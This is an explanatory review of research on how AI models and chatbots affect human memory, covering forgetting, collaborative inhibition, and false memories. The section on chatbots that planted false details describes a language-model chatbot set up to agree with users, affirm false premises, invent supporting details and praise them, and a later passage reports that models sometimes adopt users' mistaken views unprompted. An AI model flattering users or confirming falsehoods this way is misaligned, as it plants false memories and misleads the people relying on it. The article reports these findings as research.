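Of the 120 students, 85 took the final test, in almost equal numbers from each group. Nobody monitored whether the other group avoided AI, though if some of them cheated, the true gap is probably larger. More seriously, no one tested the students at the time of their talks. The paper shows ChatGPT users forgetting faster by assuming that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may instead have learned less and forgotten at the same rate.

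The test also covered every topic in the course of talks, while each student had prepared only one. The gap of 11 percentage points is about two questions out of 20. Unless there were very few topics, not many more than two questions can have been on a student's own topic, so much of the gap probably came from topics the student had not prepared. Perhaps students who read textbooks for longer learned more about the field. That would still be a disadvantage of studying with ChatGPT, but it is different from forgetting what ChatGPT had explained.

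Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which 54 people wrote essays with an AI model, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of the AI users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. The study was small, and a published comment has criticised its analysis, but the result is not very surprising, because people tend to remember sentences they worked out for themselves.

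Forgetting particular material is different from losing the ability to remember. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Good cognitive health may be a cause of technology use rather than a result, since it makes new technology easier to take up. Most of the technology studied was also unlike a system that writes the user's sentences. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether the results will differ for generative AI.

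### When AI helps people remember

In two online experiments from spring 2024, AI-written text did better than human writing. In the first, 193 Americans read a text of about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either a summary by ChatGPT or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read ChatGPT's summary answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). However, the summary had an unfair advantage because the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to include the relevant information.

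The second experiment removed that advantage. The researchers had ChatGPT write the summaries without reference to the questions, then chose questions that every text could answer. About 1,900 people read either these summaries or Wikipedia articles of similar length, on the strike and on student protests in 1968. The gap was the same size as in the first experiment. Knowing that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, and ChatGPT's readers still did better than Wikipedia's when the researchers gave the summaries a conservative or liberal slant. ChatGPT's sentences were shorter and easier to read, which is a likely reason its readers did better, but the experiments used too few texts to be sure.

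Those readers answered the questions right after reading, so we don't know how they would have done 45 days later. They also had much less work to hand over to an assistant than Barcaui's students did, because they all had one finished text to read and didn't have to find sources or prepare a talk.

The results differ when AI also replaces the search. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of them, including one in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter and less original advice.

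In another experiment, 1,979 people saw the same information either as a set of linked web pages or as a single summary. The summary again led to thinner advice, so the earlier result was not just because Google had shown people more facts. Adding links to the AI's answer didn't help. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who had read the summary had little motivation to open the sources. In an earlier study of students, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that AI reduced mental effort compared with a search engine, but also reduced depth.

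These experiments don't strictly test memory. Someone may write only two lines of advice because they know little about gardening or because they don't want to write more. ChatGPT users put less effort into the writing, so limited knowledge and low effort probably both contributed.

In *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?*, Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026) had people study random five-letter acronyms with the help of mnemonics, which are phrases or other devices that make something easier to remember. Participants made up their own mnemonics for some acronyms and typed out ones from ChatGPT for others. They did worse with ChatGPT's mnemonics, both at recognising what they had studied and at recalling it from a cue.

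The same thing happened when Kazatchkova and colleagues gave people equal time for both kinds of mnemonic, so time saved can't be the whole explanation. This fits with the drop in memory that Kelly and Risko could not explain by study time. Making up a mnemonic, unlike typing out someone else's, forces a person to look closely at the letters and connect them to something they already know.

The mixed results on AI and memory may partly reflect what people would have done without it. Someone who would have read a dense article can take in more from a clearer one, because they spend less effort untangling sentences and can focus on the facts. But people who use AI instead of comparing several sources or putting the material into their own words lose practice that would have helped them remember it. The timing of the test may also matter, because the clearest gains from AI summaries appeared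 within minutes, while Barcaui's test came weeks later.

Barcaui suggests that students first study and quiz themselves without AI, then use it to check their answers and fill the gaps. The same order could work for a meeting. If Nadia would otherwise have written the notes herself, she could still write three or four lines from memory before she opens the assistant's version. If she would otherwise have read a rambling transcript, she will probably remember more from a clear summary by the assistant.

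## Does recalling with an assistant suppress what a person would have remembered alone?

Writing a few lines from memory before opening the assistant's version could also protect what the user already remembers. People who recall something together usually produce less in total than they would have separately, because hearing each other's memories interferes with their own recall. Printed reminders can interfere in much the same way, so an assistant's summary might keep a user, at least for a while, from recalling details it leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested this with an assistant, and the closest experiment, which used words on a screen, is harder to interpret than its main result suggests.

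### How three people can recall less together than apart

To study how people remember together, Weldon and Bellinger (1997), in *Collective Memory*, tested 192 students in groups of three. The students rated each of 40 pictures and words without knowing that a memory test would follow. After solving mazes for five minutes, they had seven minutes to write down everything they could remember, either alone or as a group with one member taking notes. They then took a second recall test.

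A small example shows how researchers score a nominal group. Suppose three colleagues separately list what they remember of a meeting:

- Owen: the printer's quote, the budget, the venue
- Nadia: the budget, the launch date, the mailing list
- Priya: the venue, the mailing list, the photographs

That makes nine entries, but three are repeats, so the nominal group scores six. If three similar colleagues recall the meeting together and come up with only five, the shortfall of one is collaborative inhibition.

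Weldon and Bellinger's collaborating groups recalled 48% of the items, averaged over two attempts. This was more than the average individual (28%) and the best individual in each trio (36%), but less than the nominal groups (57%). In a second experiment, students heard a folk tale instead. The collaborating groups again recalled less than nominal groups, even though the plot might have given them a shared structure to work from.

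In *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, Marion and Thorley (2016) combined 75 effect sizes from 64 studies and found that collaborative inhibition is robust. In a separate analysis of 27 effect sizes, they found that recalling in a group generally helps people remember more on their own afterwards. In Weldon and Bellinger's experiment, people who had first recalled in a group later recalled 40% of the items on their own, compared with 30% for those who had first recalled alone.

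The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different memories. Group members can relearn things they had forgotten when others mention them, but they become worse at remembering things that nobody mentions. Someone who reads an assistant's summary would therefore remember its contents better, but might have more trouble remembering what it omits.

### Why other people's memories get in the way

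Reduced effort in groups does not seem to fully explain inhibition, which persists when experimenters give groups more reason to try or make members take turns so that nobody can leave the work to others. Guynn reports a consensus that the causes are mainly cognitive, although social ones may still contribute.

The leading explanation, which Barbara Basden and colleagues proposed in 1997, is retrieval strategy disruption. Everyone organises what they learn in their own way and recalls it best in that order. Owen might go round the table in his mind, while Nadia works through the agenda. When Nadia mentions the venue, Owen loses his place and may never recall the colleague in the corner. In one experiment, Basden and colleagues made groups finish each category of words before starting the next. Inhibition disappeared, as it should if clashing orders cause it. Other researchers later found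 inhibition even when groups followed the same rule, perhaps because they used more common examples of each category.

Retrieval inhibition would be more serious, because it would mean that hearing some items weakens a listener's memory of the rest. If Owen has only lost his place, he should remember the missing items once he is alone and can go back to his own order. But if his memory of them has weakened, he will still be unable to recall some, and may not even recognise them.

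People often recover what they missed when recalling with others, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds*, some of it can remain inhibited, which can impair later recognition. Marion and Thorley conclude that disruption is the best general explanation for what people miss, and that inhibition may also contribute. The difference would matter for assistants, because a user can close a summary that only disrupts recall and try again later, but if the summary weakens other memories, closing it may not bring them back.

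Angne, Cornell and Zhang, in *A context-based model of collaborative inhibition during memory search*, give a more exact account in the form of a computer model. They started with an existing model of how one person recalls a list. Suppose someone studies the words "apple", "dog", "tree" and "boat":

1. The person has a mental context, a mixture of whatever has recently been on their mind. "Apple" becomes linked to the context of that moment and then becomes part of the context itself. "Dog" becomes linked to this new context, and so on, while the traces of earlier words fade.
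2. At the test, the person is most likely to recall a word whose original context resembles their present one.
3. Each word they recall changes their context again, which steers them towards words with a similar meaning or words they studied at around the same time. This continues until they give up.
4. In a group, each member also hears the words that others recall. With probability p, a word changes the listener's context just as if the listener had recalled it. Otherwise, the listener ignores it.

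Only the last step of the model is new. Angne and colleagues tested it on data from an online experiment in which 1,076 people studied 60 words and recalled them alone or in groups of two to sixteen. They set every value except p using the people who recalled alone, then found that a p of 0.2 best matched the groups, as if listeners took in one word in five. When p is zero, the simulated groups do as well as nominal groups, and inhibition appears at any higher value. The members' contexts grow alike, so they search the same part of memory and miss words stored elsewhere. Angne and colleagues compare them to mushroom pickers in a forest who keep drifting towards one another.

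The model produces inhibition without suppressing the unmentioned words, which makes it simpler than some competing models. That doesn't rule out suppression. An older model with different assumptions predicted a similar amount of inhibition, and the data came from a single recall session, so they can't show whether people later recalled the missing words.

The last step doesn't require the word to come from a person. Angne and colleagues suggest extending the model to reminders from an experimenter, and a summary would be a natural case to try next. Someone who reads a summary carefully probably takes in far more than one item in five, so it could strongly influence where they search in memory.

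### When the effect shrinks or disappears

Inhibition is more reliable in groups of three or four than in pairs. In the data that Angne and colleagues used, it was significant for groups of three and four but not for groups of two, eight or sixteen. Their model also shows inhibition dropping in the largest groups, because sixteen people recalling separately cover nearly the whole list and can do little better than a collaborating group. Inhibition might therefore be weak for a user and an assistant, who are a pair. But group size may be the wrong basis for comparison, because a partner in these experiments offers one word at a time, while an assistant's summary offers a dozen details at once.

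Familiarity may reduce inhibition, since people who know each other well can guess what the other is thinking. Marion and Thorley found more inhibition among strangers, but individual studies disagree. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, which pooled 185 effect sizes, cites studies in which couples showed no inhibition, while Guynn cites others in which married couples showed as much as anyone else. The same meta-analysis describes experiments in which inhibition disappeared after people had judged how well they had learned the material. Nobody knows why this works, but a user could easily make the same judgment at the end of a meeting.

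People also interfere less with one another's recall when they have studied the material together or in the same order. If the interference comes from recalling things in different orders, a meeting summary in chronological order should disrupt an attendee's recall less than one arranged by topic. That is a guess, but researchers could easily test it.

Delay may be the most important factor for users of assistants. Guynn describes three experiments in which groups showed inhibition soon after studying but not later. The researchers compared tests given immediately and after a week, after 7 minutes and 2 hours, and after 5 minutes and 24 hours. A likely reason is that people gradually lose their own organisation of the material, so others have less to disrupt, while reminders become more useful. A summary would therefore be most likely to interfere if it arrived just as a meeting ended. The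 same summary might do no harm three weeks later and could even help.

Inhibition also disappeared in an experiment in which people divided their attention while studying, presumably because they had done little to organise the material in their own way. People who pay less attention to a meeting because an assistant is taking notes might likewise have less organisation for the assistant's summary to disrupt, but they would also remember less of the meeting in the first place.

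In *Does Collaboration Help or Hurt Recall?*, Hood, Whillock and colleagues found more inhibition in people with lower working memory capacity, roughly the ability to hold information in mind while dealing with something else. These people may struggle to hold on to their own memories while a partner is talking. A user can ignore a written summary more easily than a partner, but only if they think to look away.

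The effect persists when people work through a screen, although one experiment seemed to show otherwise. In it, 96 students took part remotely and recalled a word list alone or in a group chat. Groups recalled 48.7% of the words, and nominal groups, which pool the answers of people working alone, recalled 48.2%. The chat groups did about as well as groups in a laboratory, but the students working alone recalled only about 19% each, compared with about 30% for similar students in a laboratory.

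In a follow-up with 90 students, the researchers used a shorter list, warned everyone about the memory test and gave them a demanding target. Inhibition returned, with recall at 54.6% for groups and 63.8% for nominal groups. Because the researchers changed several things at once, low motivation is only the most likely explanation for the first result. Still, it matters for testing an assistant, which can easily look harmless if the people recalling without it are not really trying.

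### The same reminders from people and from a screen

Psychologists found a similar problem with printed reminders decades ago. In a part-list cuing experiment, people study a list of words and then try to recall it, some of them while looking at a random selection of the words. Those who see these reminders often recall fewer of the remaining words than those who don't.

*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) argues that why reminders impair recall depends on how people studied. If people linked the words together well, for example by going through the list several times, reminders disrupt the order in which they would recall them, and the missing words return once the reminders are gone. If they saw the list once and had no particular method, reminders seem to inhibit the other words, and the loss persists. A meeting happens only once but has a natural order, so it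 is hard to say which case it resembles.

Reminders can also help. People who had seen a list once and tried to recall it 48 hours later did better with reminders than without. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that by then people have trouble recalling the situation in which they saw the list, and the reminders bring it back.

A conversation differs from a printed list in several ways, including when the reminders appear and which ones they are. Peña, Pepe and Rajaram (2026), in *How Social Is Social Memory?*, set out to isolate the effect of the source. Peña and colleagues tested 270 students in two experiments with a list of 90 words. Some students recalled the list in groups of three. For each group member, a student working alone saw on a screen the words that the other two members had recalled, in the same order. The remaining students recalled the list alone without reminders. Peña and colleagues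 then pooled the answers of the students who had worked alone, three at a time:

| How the three students recalled | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, without reminders | 62% | 56% |
| Together | 48% | 47% |
| Separately, with reminders on a screen | 41% | 43% |

Both the groups and the students with on-screen reminders scored significantly lower than the students without reminders. In the first experiment, the students with on-screen reminders also scored significantly lower than the groups. In the second, where students had to read the reminders aloud, that difference was not significant.

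This is the closest thing to evidence that a machine's words can suppress memories the way a person's words do, but the harm looks larger than it was in the pooled scores because students got no credit for a word the screen had already shown them. Each word that a group member recalled appeared on the screens of two of the three students matched with that group, so only one of the three could still get credit for recalling it.

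As a rough calculation, suppose that reminders did no harm and that everyone had a 29% chance of recalling any given word, the average for students without reminders in the first experiment. Three students without reminders would cover about 64% of the list between them, close to the 62% they actually scored. Three students with reminders would score only about 47%, or somewhat more if they recalled some words before the screen showed them. The scoring could therefore account for much of the drop to 41%.

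Individual scores avoid this problem, and they are less alarming. In the first experiment, students with reminders recalled 26% of the words that the screen had not shown them, compared with 29% for students without reminders, a difference that just missed significance. In the second, students with reminders did slightly better, averaging 32% compared with 27%, although Peña and colleagues describe this pattern too as an impairment.

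Everyone later recalled the list again, alone and without reminders. In Peña and colleagues' first experiment, students who had seen reminders still recalled fewer of the other words (27%) than students who had never seen any (32%), and so did former group members (25%). In the second experiment, all three averages were between 28% and 31%, with no significant difference. It is therefore uncertain whether reminders cause any lasting loss, whether they come from people or from a screen.

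The individual effect may have been small because the reminders appeared gradually. In earlier research that Peña and colleagues review, reminders did more harm when they all appeared at the start, and sometimes did no harm when they came late. A user who reads a summary before trying to recall anything gets all the reminders at the start.

The source of a word did affect what students recalled next. They followed a partner's word with one from the same category 35% of the time in the first experiment and 34% in the second, compared with 22% and 17% when the same words appeared on a screen. One student's "shark" might prompt another's "guppy", which prompts "trout". Psychologists call this cross-cuing, and it occasionally outweighs inhibition. Peña and colleagues cite a study in which expert pilots recalled flight scenarios better together than apart, apparently by helping each other reach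 the next part of the story.

An assistant in conversation can respond to what the user has just remembered, unlike a written summary or the screen that students saw in these experiments. If the user mentions that someone brought up the venue, the assistant could ask what else people said about it. Such questions might work more like a good partner than like a list of reminders, provided the assistant doesn't supply false details.

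### What reading the summary first could cost

Suppose an assistant's summary of a meeting holds 12 details, all of them correct. Without seeing it, the user would recall 10 details, of which 5 are in the summary and 5 are not. Together, the user and the summary hold 17. Now suppose that reading the summary first leaves the user able to recall only 3 of the 5 details that it lacks:

| | Details in the summary | Details only the user recalls | Total |
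|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Summary alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| User writes notes, then reads the summary | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| User reads the summary, then adds to it | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The user who reads first ends up with 15 details, more than either the summary or their own memory could supply alone. They will probably feel, correctly, that the summary helped. But two details that no record holds are missing, and the user has no easy way to notice. If one of them was Owen's promise to get a quote, perhaps nobody will remind him.

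These numbers are invented, and two details out of five probably overstates the loss. Weldon and Bellinger's groups recalled about a sixth less than nominal groups, which for this user would mean losing less than one detail. The individual scores from Peña and colleagues are compatible with no loss. After three weeks the effect might reverse, and a user who could then recall only two of the five details unaided might recall three after reading the summary.

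Writing before reading the summary is still the safer order. Users record their own details before anything can interfere with them, and can then add whatever the summary brings to mind. Weldon and Bellinger's experiment offers slight support. On the second attempt, groups recalled 54% of the items if their members had first recalled alone and 49% if they had first recalled together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

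### The missing experiment

The closest study with an AI partner is *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery in a shop. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Some used the standard version, while others used one instructed to ask open questions, following a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, both groups averaged about 24 out of 50 on questions about the video.

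Everyone used GPT-4, so the study doesn't measure what they would have remembered without it. The questions also described details for participants to accept or reject, which tests recognition more than recall. Still, people who wrote their statements with the guided version found it useful for recalling details. One mainly remembered people falling down and someone kicking a gun away, until the assistant asked about the shelves and what people were wearing.

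A direct test would not be hard to run. Participants could watch a recorded meeting containing 40 details that researchers can score. An assistant's summary would include 20 of them, and different participants would see different halves, so that every detail is missing for some people. The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of five conditions:

- recall the meeting without a summary
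- read the summary, then recall the meeting
- recall the meeting, then read the summary and add anything else that comes to mind
- read the same text with a label saying that a colleague wrote it, then recall the meeting
- discuss the meeting with an assistant that has the same 20 details and responds to what the participant says

The main measure would be how many of the 20 details missing from the summary each person recalls. This avoids the scoring problem in the pooled results from Peña and colleagues, and using different halves ensures that the missing details are no harder than the rest. The researchers should pay for correct answers so that people working alone have a reason to try. They should test some participants after ten minutes and others after a week, then have everyone recall the meeting again the next day without help to see whether any lost details return. For a good chance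 of detecting an effect as large as the individual difference in the first experiment by Peña and colleagues (d = 0.39), they would need about 100 people per condition.

If people recalled fewer of the missing details after reading the summary, and the label made no difference, the research on groups and reminders would apply fairly directly to assistants. If discussing the meeting harmed recall less than reading about it, an assistant might do better to ask what the user remembers before showing its own version.

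## Do an assistant's false details become the user's own memories?

A summary can add things to a user's memory as well as interfere with it. If an assistant wrongly reports that the team agreed to launch in May, the user may come to "remember" the agreement as well as believe it happened. Psychologists have repeatedly found that one person's mistakes can enter another person's memory, and several teams have now run similar experiments with machines. Researchers set up most of those machines to give false information, so the experiments show how easily people take on false details, but not how often ordinary assistants cause false memories.

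### How one person's mistake becomes another's memory

Psychologists call this the social contagion of memory. In the standard experiment, which dates from 2001, a participant and a confederate, who poses as another participant but works for the researchers, look at photographs of six household scenes, such as a kitchen and a toolbox. The two then take turns recalling objects until each has named six from every scene. Six of the 36 objects the confederate names are not in the photographs (Numbers, Meade and Perga, 2014, *The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability*).

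Participants then recall the scenes on their own. In the original experiment, they listed more of the false objects than people who had not heard the confederate suggest them. The effect was stronger when participants had seen each scene for 15 seconds instead of 60. It was also stronger when the object suited the scene, so participants falsely recalled a toaster more often than oven mitts.

Four more experiments followed in 2002. The effect persisted when the researchers explicitly warned participants that the other person's answers might give them false memories, and when the test let participants say that an object had come from the other person. Participants were more likely to falsely remember an object the more often they encountered it. A real confederate influenced participants' answers on a recognition test more than a simulated one did, which is some reason to expect less contagion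 from a machine. Numbers and colleagues note that warnings have reduced contagion in other studies, so warnings seem to help but not to eliminate it.

Repeating a false detail can make people much more likely to recall it. Huff, Davis and Meade (2013), in *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, replaced the confederate with written lists supposedly left by five earlier participants. In their first experiment, with 72 students, people recalled 6% of the false objects when no list mentioned them, 15% when one list did and 40% when four did. But the four lists seemed to come from four witnesses who agreed, whereas an assistant that repeats a wrong entry from its memory is one source. Users might discount the repetition for that reason, or they might find the detail more familiar each time.

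People also seem surprisingly bad at adjusting to a partner's mistakes. Numbers and colleagues varied whether none, a third, two-thirds or all of the confederate's suggestions were false, then compared how often participants recalled the same 12 false objects. The rate was 15% when none of the suggestions were false, 38% when a third were and 32% when all were. Participants did not rate the partner who was always wrong as significantly less credible. In later experiments, participants resisted the false objects only if they had watched the partner do badly on a practice round of the same task, and then only in recognition, not in recall. Someone who catches an assistant in a mistake about a recipe may therefore be no more careful with its account of a meeting.

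Numbers and colleagues also asked participants whether they remembered something specific about each object or just knew it had been there. For most of the false objects, participants said they just knew. If the user picks up the May launch in the same way, they are more likely to feel sure that the team agreed to it than to picture it happening.

### When the partner is a machine

People may adopt a partner's answer because they think the partner knows better or because they want to get along. Few people feel a need to get along with a machine, so machines should have less influence than human partners if wanting to get along is the main reason.

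*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) compared AI and human partners in three experiments. Participants looked at household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered two-choice questions about them. For some questions, they first saw a partner's choice. The researchers told one group that this partner was an image-classifying AI and the other group that it was a person. In the first two experiments, both partners were right only half the time, so following them was no better than guessing.

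Participants followed the AI about as much as the person. They followed either partner more when the researchers said it was right eight times in ten rather than six. They also gave more weight to answers labelled "likely" or "very likely" than to those labelled "as likely as not", although the answers were equally unreliable under all three labels. In the first experiment, participants trusted their own memory less relative to the AI's than relative to the human partner's. That difference disappeared in the second experiment, when every answer had a label.

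So the AI label did not protect people. But participants saw only the human partner's answers, not the partner, so politeness may not have mattered much for either partner. More importantly, Allan and colleagues measured what people chose while the partner's answer was fresh in their minds. People may have picked that answer because they thought it was probably right, without remembering anything falsely.

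Huang, Cheng and Rajaram followed the original contagion experiment more closely in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023). In two experiments with 120 people in total, a social robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before a recognition test. The robot was as influential as a human, and participants falsely recognised 77% of the words it had misinformed them about.

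The robot can't have caused all of those errors, because people also falsely recognise things that nobody has suggested. In the experiments by Huff and colleagues, people who had not practised recalling the scenes placed about 30% of the unsuggested objects in them. Those experiments used household objects, not words, so this is only a rough guide to how many errors the robot's participants would have made anyway. Even so, 77% is a high rate for material with no emotional content or importance.

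Huang and colleagues then had the robot warn people that it was unsure of the misinformation. A single warning did not reduce false memories. Warnings about particular items made people more cautious overall but did not stop those items from becoming false memories. This seems to conflict with the finding that people gave less weight to answers labelled as uncertain. Timing probably explains the difference. Participants in the AI experiments could see the label when they decided, whereas the robot's listeners had to remember its warning until the test. By then, they might have found a word familiar but forgotten the warning about it. If so, an assistant's general notice that it can make mistakes would do little to help a user trying to remember a meeting three weeks later.

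### Chatbots that planted false details

The best-known chatbot experiment simulated a police interview. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. After some filler tasks, one group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false premise. One was about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

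Some people answered these questions in a written survey, and some answered a scripted chatbot that just asked one after another. The rest talked to a chatbot that used a language model. The researchers had told it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said that there had been a camera, it confirmed this, suggested what the camera had probably recorded and praised their attention to detail. These are the shares of the five false details that people accepted on the memory test:

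| What people did after the video | Tested the same day | Tested a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On average, users accepted 36.4% of the false details, though the paper sometimes describes this figure as the share of users who were misled.

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so having a chatbot ask the questions made little difference. The agreeable chatbot's larger effect seems to have come from its agreement and invented elaboration. People who talked to it were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who were not questioned, though not significantly more confident than those who filled in the survey.

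The false memories lasted, but the chatbot's effect looks smaller after a week. At first, its users had more than three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned. A week later they had less than twice as many, because errors in the unquestioned group had nearly doubled. Perhaps the unquestioned people guessed more as they forgot the video. The first memory test may also have misled them, since it had to mention the false details to ask about them.

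A later experiment was closer to everyday use of an assistant. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then read an AI summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot, or do neither. Some summaries and chatbots were honest, while others mixed false points with true ones. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the AI was GPT-4o and that each of the five conditions had 36 people. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the United Kingdom. Right after the summary or conversation, participants judged whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

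People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih, the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The chatbot may have done more harm than the summary because a conversation can return to a false point several times, and the user has to think about that point to reply. If so, an assistant that discusses a meeting with users instead of giving them a summary may help them recall more of their own details, but it could also make its errors more likely to stay in their memory.

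The two chatbot experiments found different effects on confidence. People misled by the agreeable chatbot, which told them they were right, became more confident in their false memories. In the later experiment, people who talked to the misleading version of GPT-4o were less confident in what they recalled than people in the other AI conditions. The misleading version introduced points that could conflict with what people had just read, and some may have noticed that something was wrong without knowing which points to reject.

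### How often could this happen in ordinary use?

An assistant's error becomes a false memory only if the user encounters it, fails to reject it and later mistakes it for their own memory. The experiments made sure that people encountered the errors. Ordinary assistants make errors less regularly, and those errors aren't designed to test memory.

Suppose a user reads 250 meeting summaries a year and one in ten contains an invented detail. If the user spots half of these 25 details and later misremembers a quarter of the rest as true, that makes roughly three false memories a year. The quarter is close to the difference in false memories between people questioned by the agreeable chatbot and people not questioned in the robbery experiment. The other numbers are guesses, and the true total could easily be several times higher or lower. Three false memories a year might not matter much unless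 one concerned something important, such as who had promised to pay for something.

But the agreeable chatbot is less artificial than it may sound. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, language models sometimes adopted a user's mistaken views without being told to, mostly on moral questions. If a user asks when the team agreed on May, and it never did, the user has supplied the false detail and the assistant only has to go along with it. An assistant that checked the recording and said there was no agreement would do the opposite of what the chatbot did in the robbery experiment.

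Contagion can also be useful. *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?* points out that the same process spreads correct information that only one person had. If the user missed Owen's promise to get a quote and an accurate summary mentions it, the user is better off remembering the promise, even if they wrongly think they heard it themselves. The harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which the contagion experiments do not measure.

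### Chatbots that mostly ask questions

A chatbot can also improve a person's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), Dando and Adam showed 90 people a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to an interviewer, a third typed an account to the chatbot, and the rest gave no account. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in person.

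The researchers scored these interviews against a list of 111 details. ChatCharlie's users recalled an average of 57 correctly, compared with 52 for people who had first spoken to an interviewer and 38 for people who had given no early account. The difference between the ChatCharlie and interviewer groups was not statistically significant. About 89% of what ChatCharlie's users reported was correct, compared with 85% for people without an early account, so they recalled more details without being less accurate.

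It is less clear whether ChatCharlie led people to invent fewer details. The paper's text reports that ChatCharlie users invented fewer than people who had given no account, but its table of averages shows slightly more (0.87 per person compared with 0.73). Both numbers are small, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

ChatCharlie asked set questions and stored the answers. It did not tell people what had happened or praise their answers, so it had little opportunity to distort their memories. The benefit probably came from recalling the robbery while it was fresh, since the human interviewer helped about as much. Writing an account on a blank page might have worked too, but the study did not test that. An assistant could help in the same way by asking attendees a few questions as soon as a meeting ends.

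In the witness-statement experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the chatbot also did the writing. One version of GPT-4 followed an interview protocol and avoided leading questions. For instance, it could ask what colour a car was, but not whether the car was red. The 15 people who used it scored no better on the facts than the 13 who used the standard version. The experiment had no comparison group that worked without AI.

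The protocol may have given people a better sense of how much they knew. Among those who used it, people who felt clearer about the event tended to score higher on the facts (a correlation of 0.55). Among those who used the standard version, people who felt clearer tended to rate GPT-4's output as more accurate (0.66), but the researchers found no link between feeling clear and scoring well on the facts. People who used the standard version also judged the intruder more harshly. With so few people and so many possible comparisons, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

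The interviews with participants are more useful for understanding how false details get through. Participants noticed when GPT-4 added sounds, because the video was silent. They were much less sure about the number of people or the colour of someone's clothes, as research on gist memory would predict. One participant thought the text might contain added details but "didn't know how to correct it". Another assumed their account was right because the assistant had not said it was wrong, although the assistant had never seen the video.

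### Does recalling first protect people?

Writing notes before reading a summary helps preserve details the summary leaves out, and it might also protect users from details the summary gets wrong. Huff and colleagues tested a version of this with human sources in three experiments of 72 students each. Before reading the lists with false objects, half of the students spent 12 minutes recalling the household scenes and the others did arithmetic.

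Recalling first did not significantly change how many false objects students later recalled in the two experiments that tested this. It did reduce errors on a source-monitoring test, which asked where each object had appeared. Across the three experiments, students who had recalled first wrongly said that 37%, 34% and 31% of the false objects had appeared in the scenes, compared with 48%, 45% and 48% for the others. Huff and colleagues suggest that early recall strengthens memory for the original scenes, but that people use this extra information only when a test prompts them to think about where an object came from.

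Those averages overstate the protection against suggestion because they include objects that none of the lists had mentioned, which recalling first also helped students reject. In the first experiment, seeing an object on four lists raised the rate of false placements by 30 percentage points for students who had recalled first and by 32 points for the others. The gap was wider in the third experiment (18 points compared with 34), but not significantly. In that experiment, students who had recalled first also recognised fewer of the real objects (46% compared with 66%), so some of the benefit may have come from their being more cautious.

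Early recall can also preserve a person's own mistakes. In the first experiment, students listed 9% of the false objects before anyone had suggested them, and they tended to list the same ones again later. In the second experiment, students usually dropped these errors when the researchers marked each answer right or wrong. A user who writes notes from memory would also benefit from checking important points against a recording.

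Other researchers have found that testing people first can make them more suggestible. Huff and colleagues describe experiments in which people heard a narrative that changed some details of an event they had seen. Those who had first answered questions about the event were more likely to adopt the changes, perhaps because the questions had drawn their attention to those details. In these experiments, the false details contradicted what people had seen and seemed to come from the experimenter, whereas the lists of household objects only added things and seemed to come from people as likely to be wrong as anyone else.

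An assistant's summary could resemble either. It might add an agreement that nobody made or change the date of a real one, and some users will treat the summary as the official record. So we can't assume that recalling first makes a user's memory more resistant to an assistant's errors. Written notes have a separate advantage because the user can reread them later. If the notes record that Nadia only suggested May, and nobody has changed the file since, the user can see that the summary differs, even if they now remember an agreement.

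## Do people notice when a record they rely on is wrong?

Rereading old notes helps only if the notes are still correct, or if the user would notice that they weren't. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo tested this by secretly adding a word to lists that participants had just typed. Most people accepted the added word, and many still thought they had studied it after the file was gone. A specific warning helped a good deal. But the experiments used plain text files, and an assistant can make errors that are probably harder to spot than an extra word.

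### The endorsement problem

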